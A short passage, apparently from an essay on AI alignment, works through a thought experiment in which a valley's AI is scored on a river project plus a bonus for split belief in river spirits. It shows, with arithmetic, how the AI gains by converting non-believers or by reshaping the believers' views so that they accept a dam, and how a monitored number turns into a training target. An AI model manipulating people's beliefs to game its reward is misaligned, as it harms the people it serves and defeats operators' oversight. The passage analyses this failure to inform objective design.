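Suppose the valley's AI receives a bonus that is 0 when everybody agrees about the spirits and rises to 50 when the valley is evenly split. With *b* believers, the bonus is 2*b* − 0.02*b*². The bonus is currently 48, so building the barrier scores 66 + 48 = 114. Turning everybody against the belief would score only 100, so the bonus prevents that campaign. But the AI could score more than 114 by converting 25 of the sixty non-believers and leaving the river alone. With 65 believers, an untouched river scores 79 and the bonus is 45.5, for a total of 124.5.

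The AI would score higher still if the forty came to think that a yearly rite kept the spirits content beside a dam. The dam would then score 99, and the bonus would stay at 48 because there would still be forty believers, for a total of 147. The bonus depends on how many people believe in the spirits, but the AI gains most when that belief no longer affects what they want done with the river. Rewarding diversity in this way would favour differences in belief that don't hinder the AI.

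A bonus for keeping exactly forty believers would remove the incentive to recruit more, but the AI would gain by talking people out of leaving the religion. Operators could instead monitor the number of believers without including it in the score. That works as long as they use what they learn to investigate the AI. If they retrain it whenever the number falls and keep the version that does best, the number becomes part of what training rewards.
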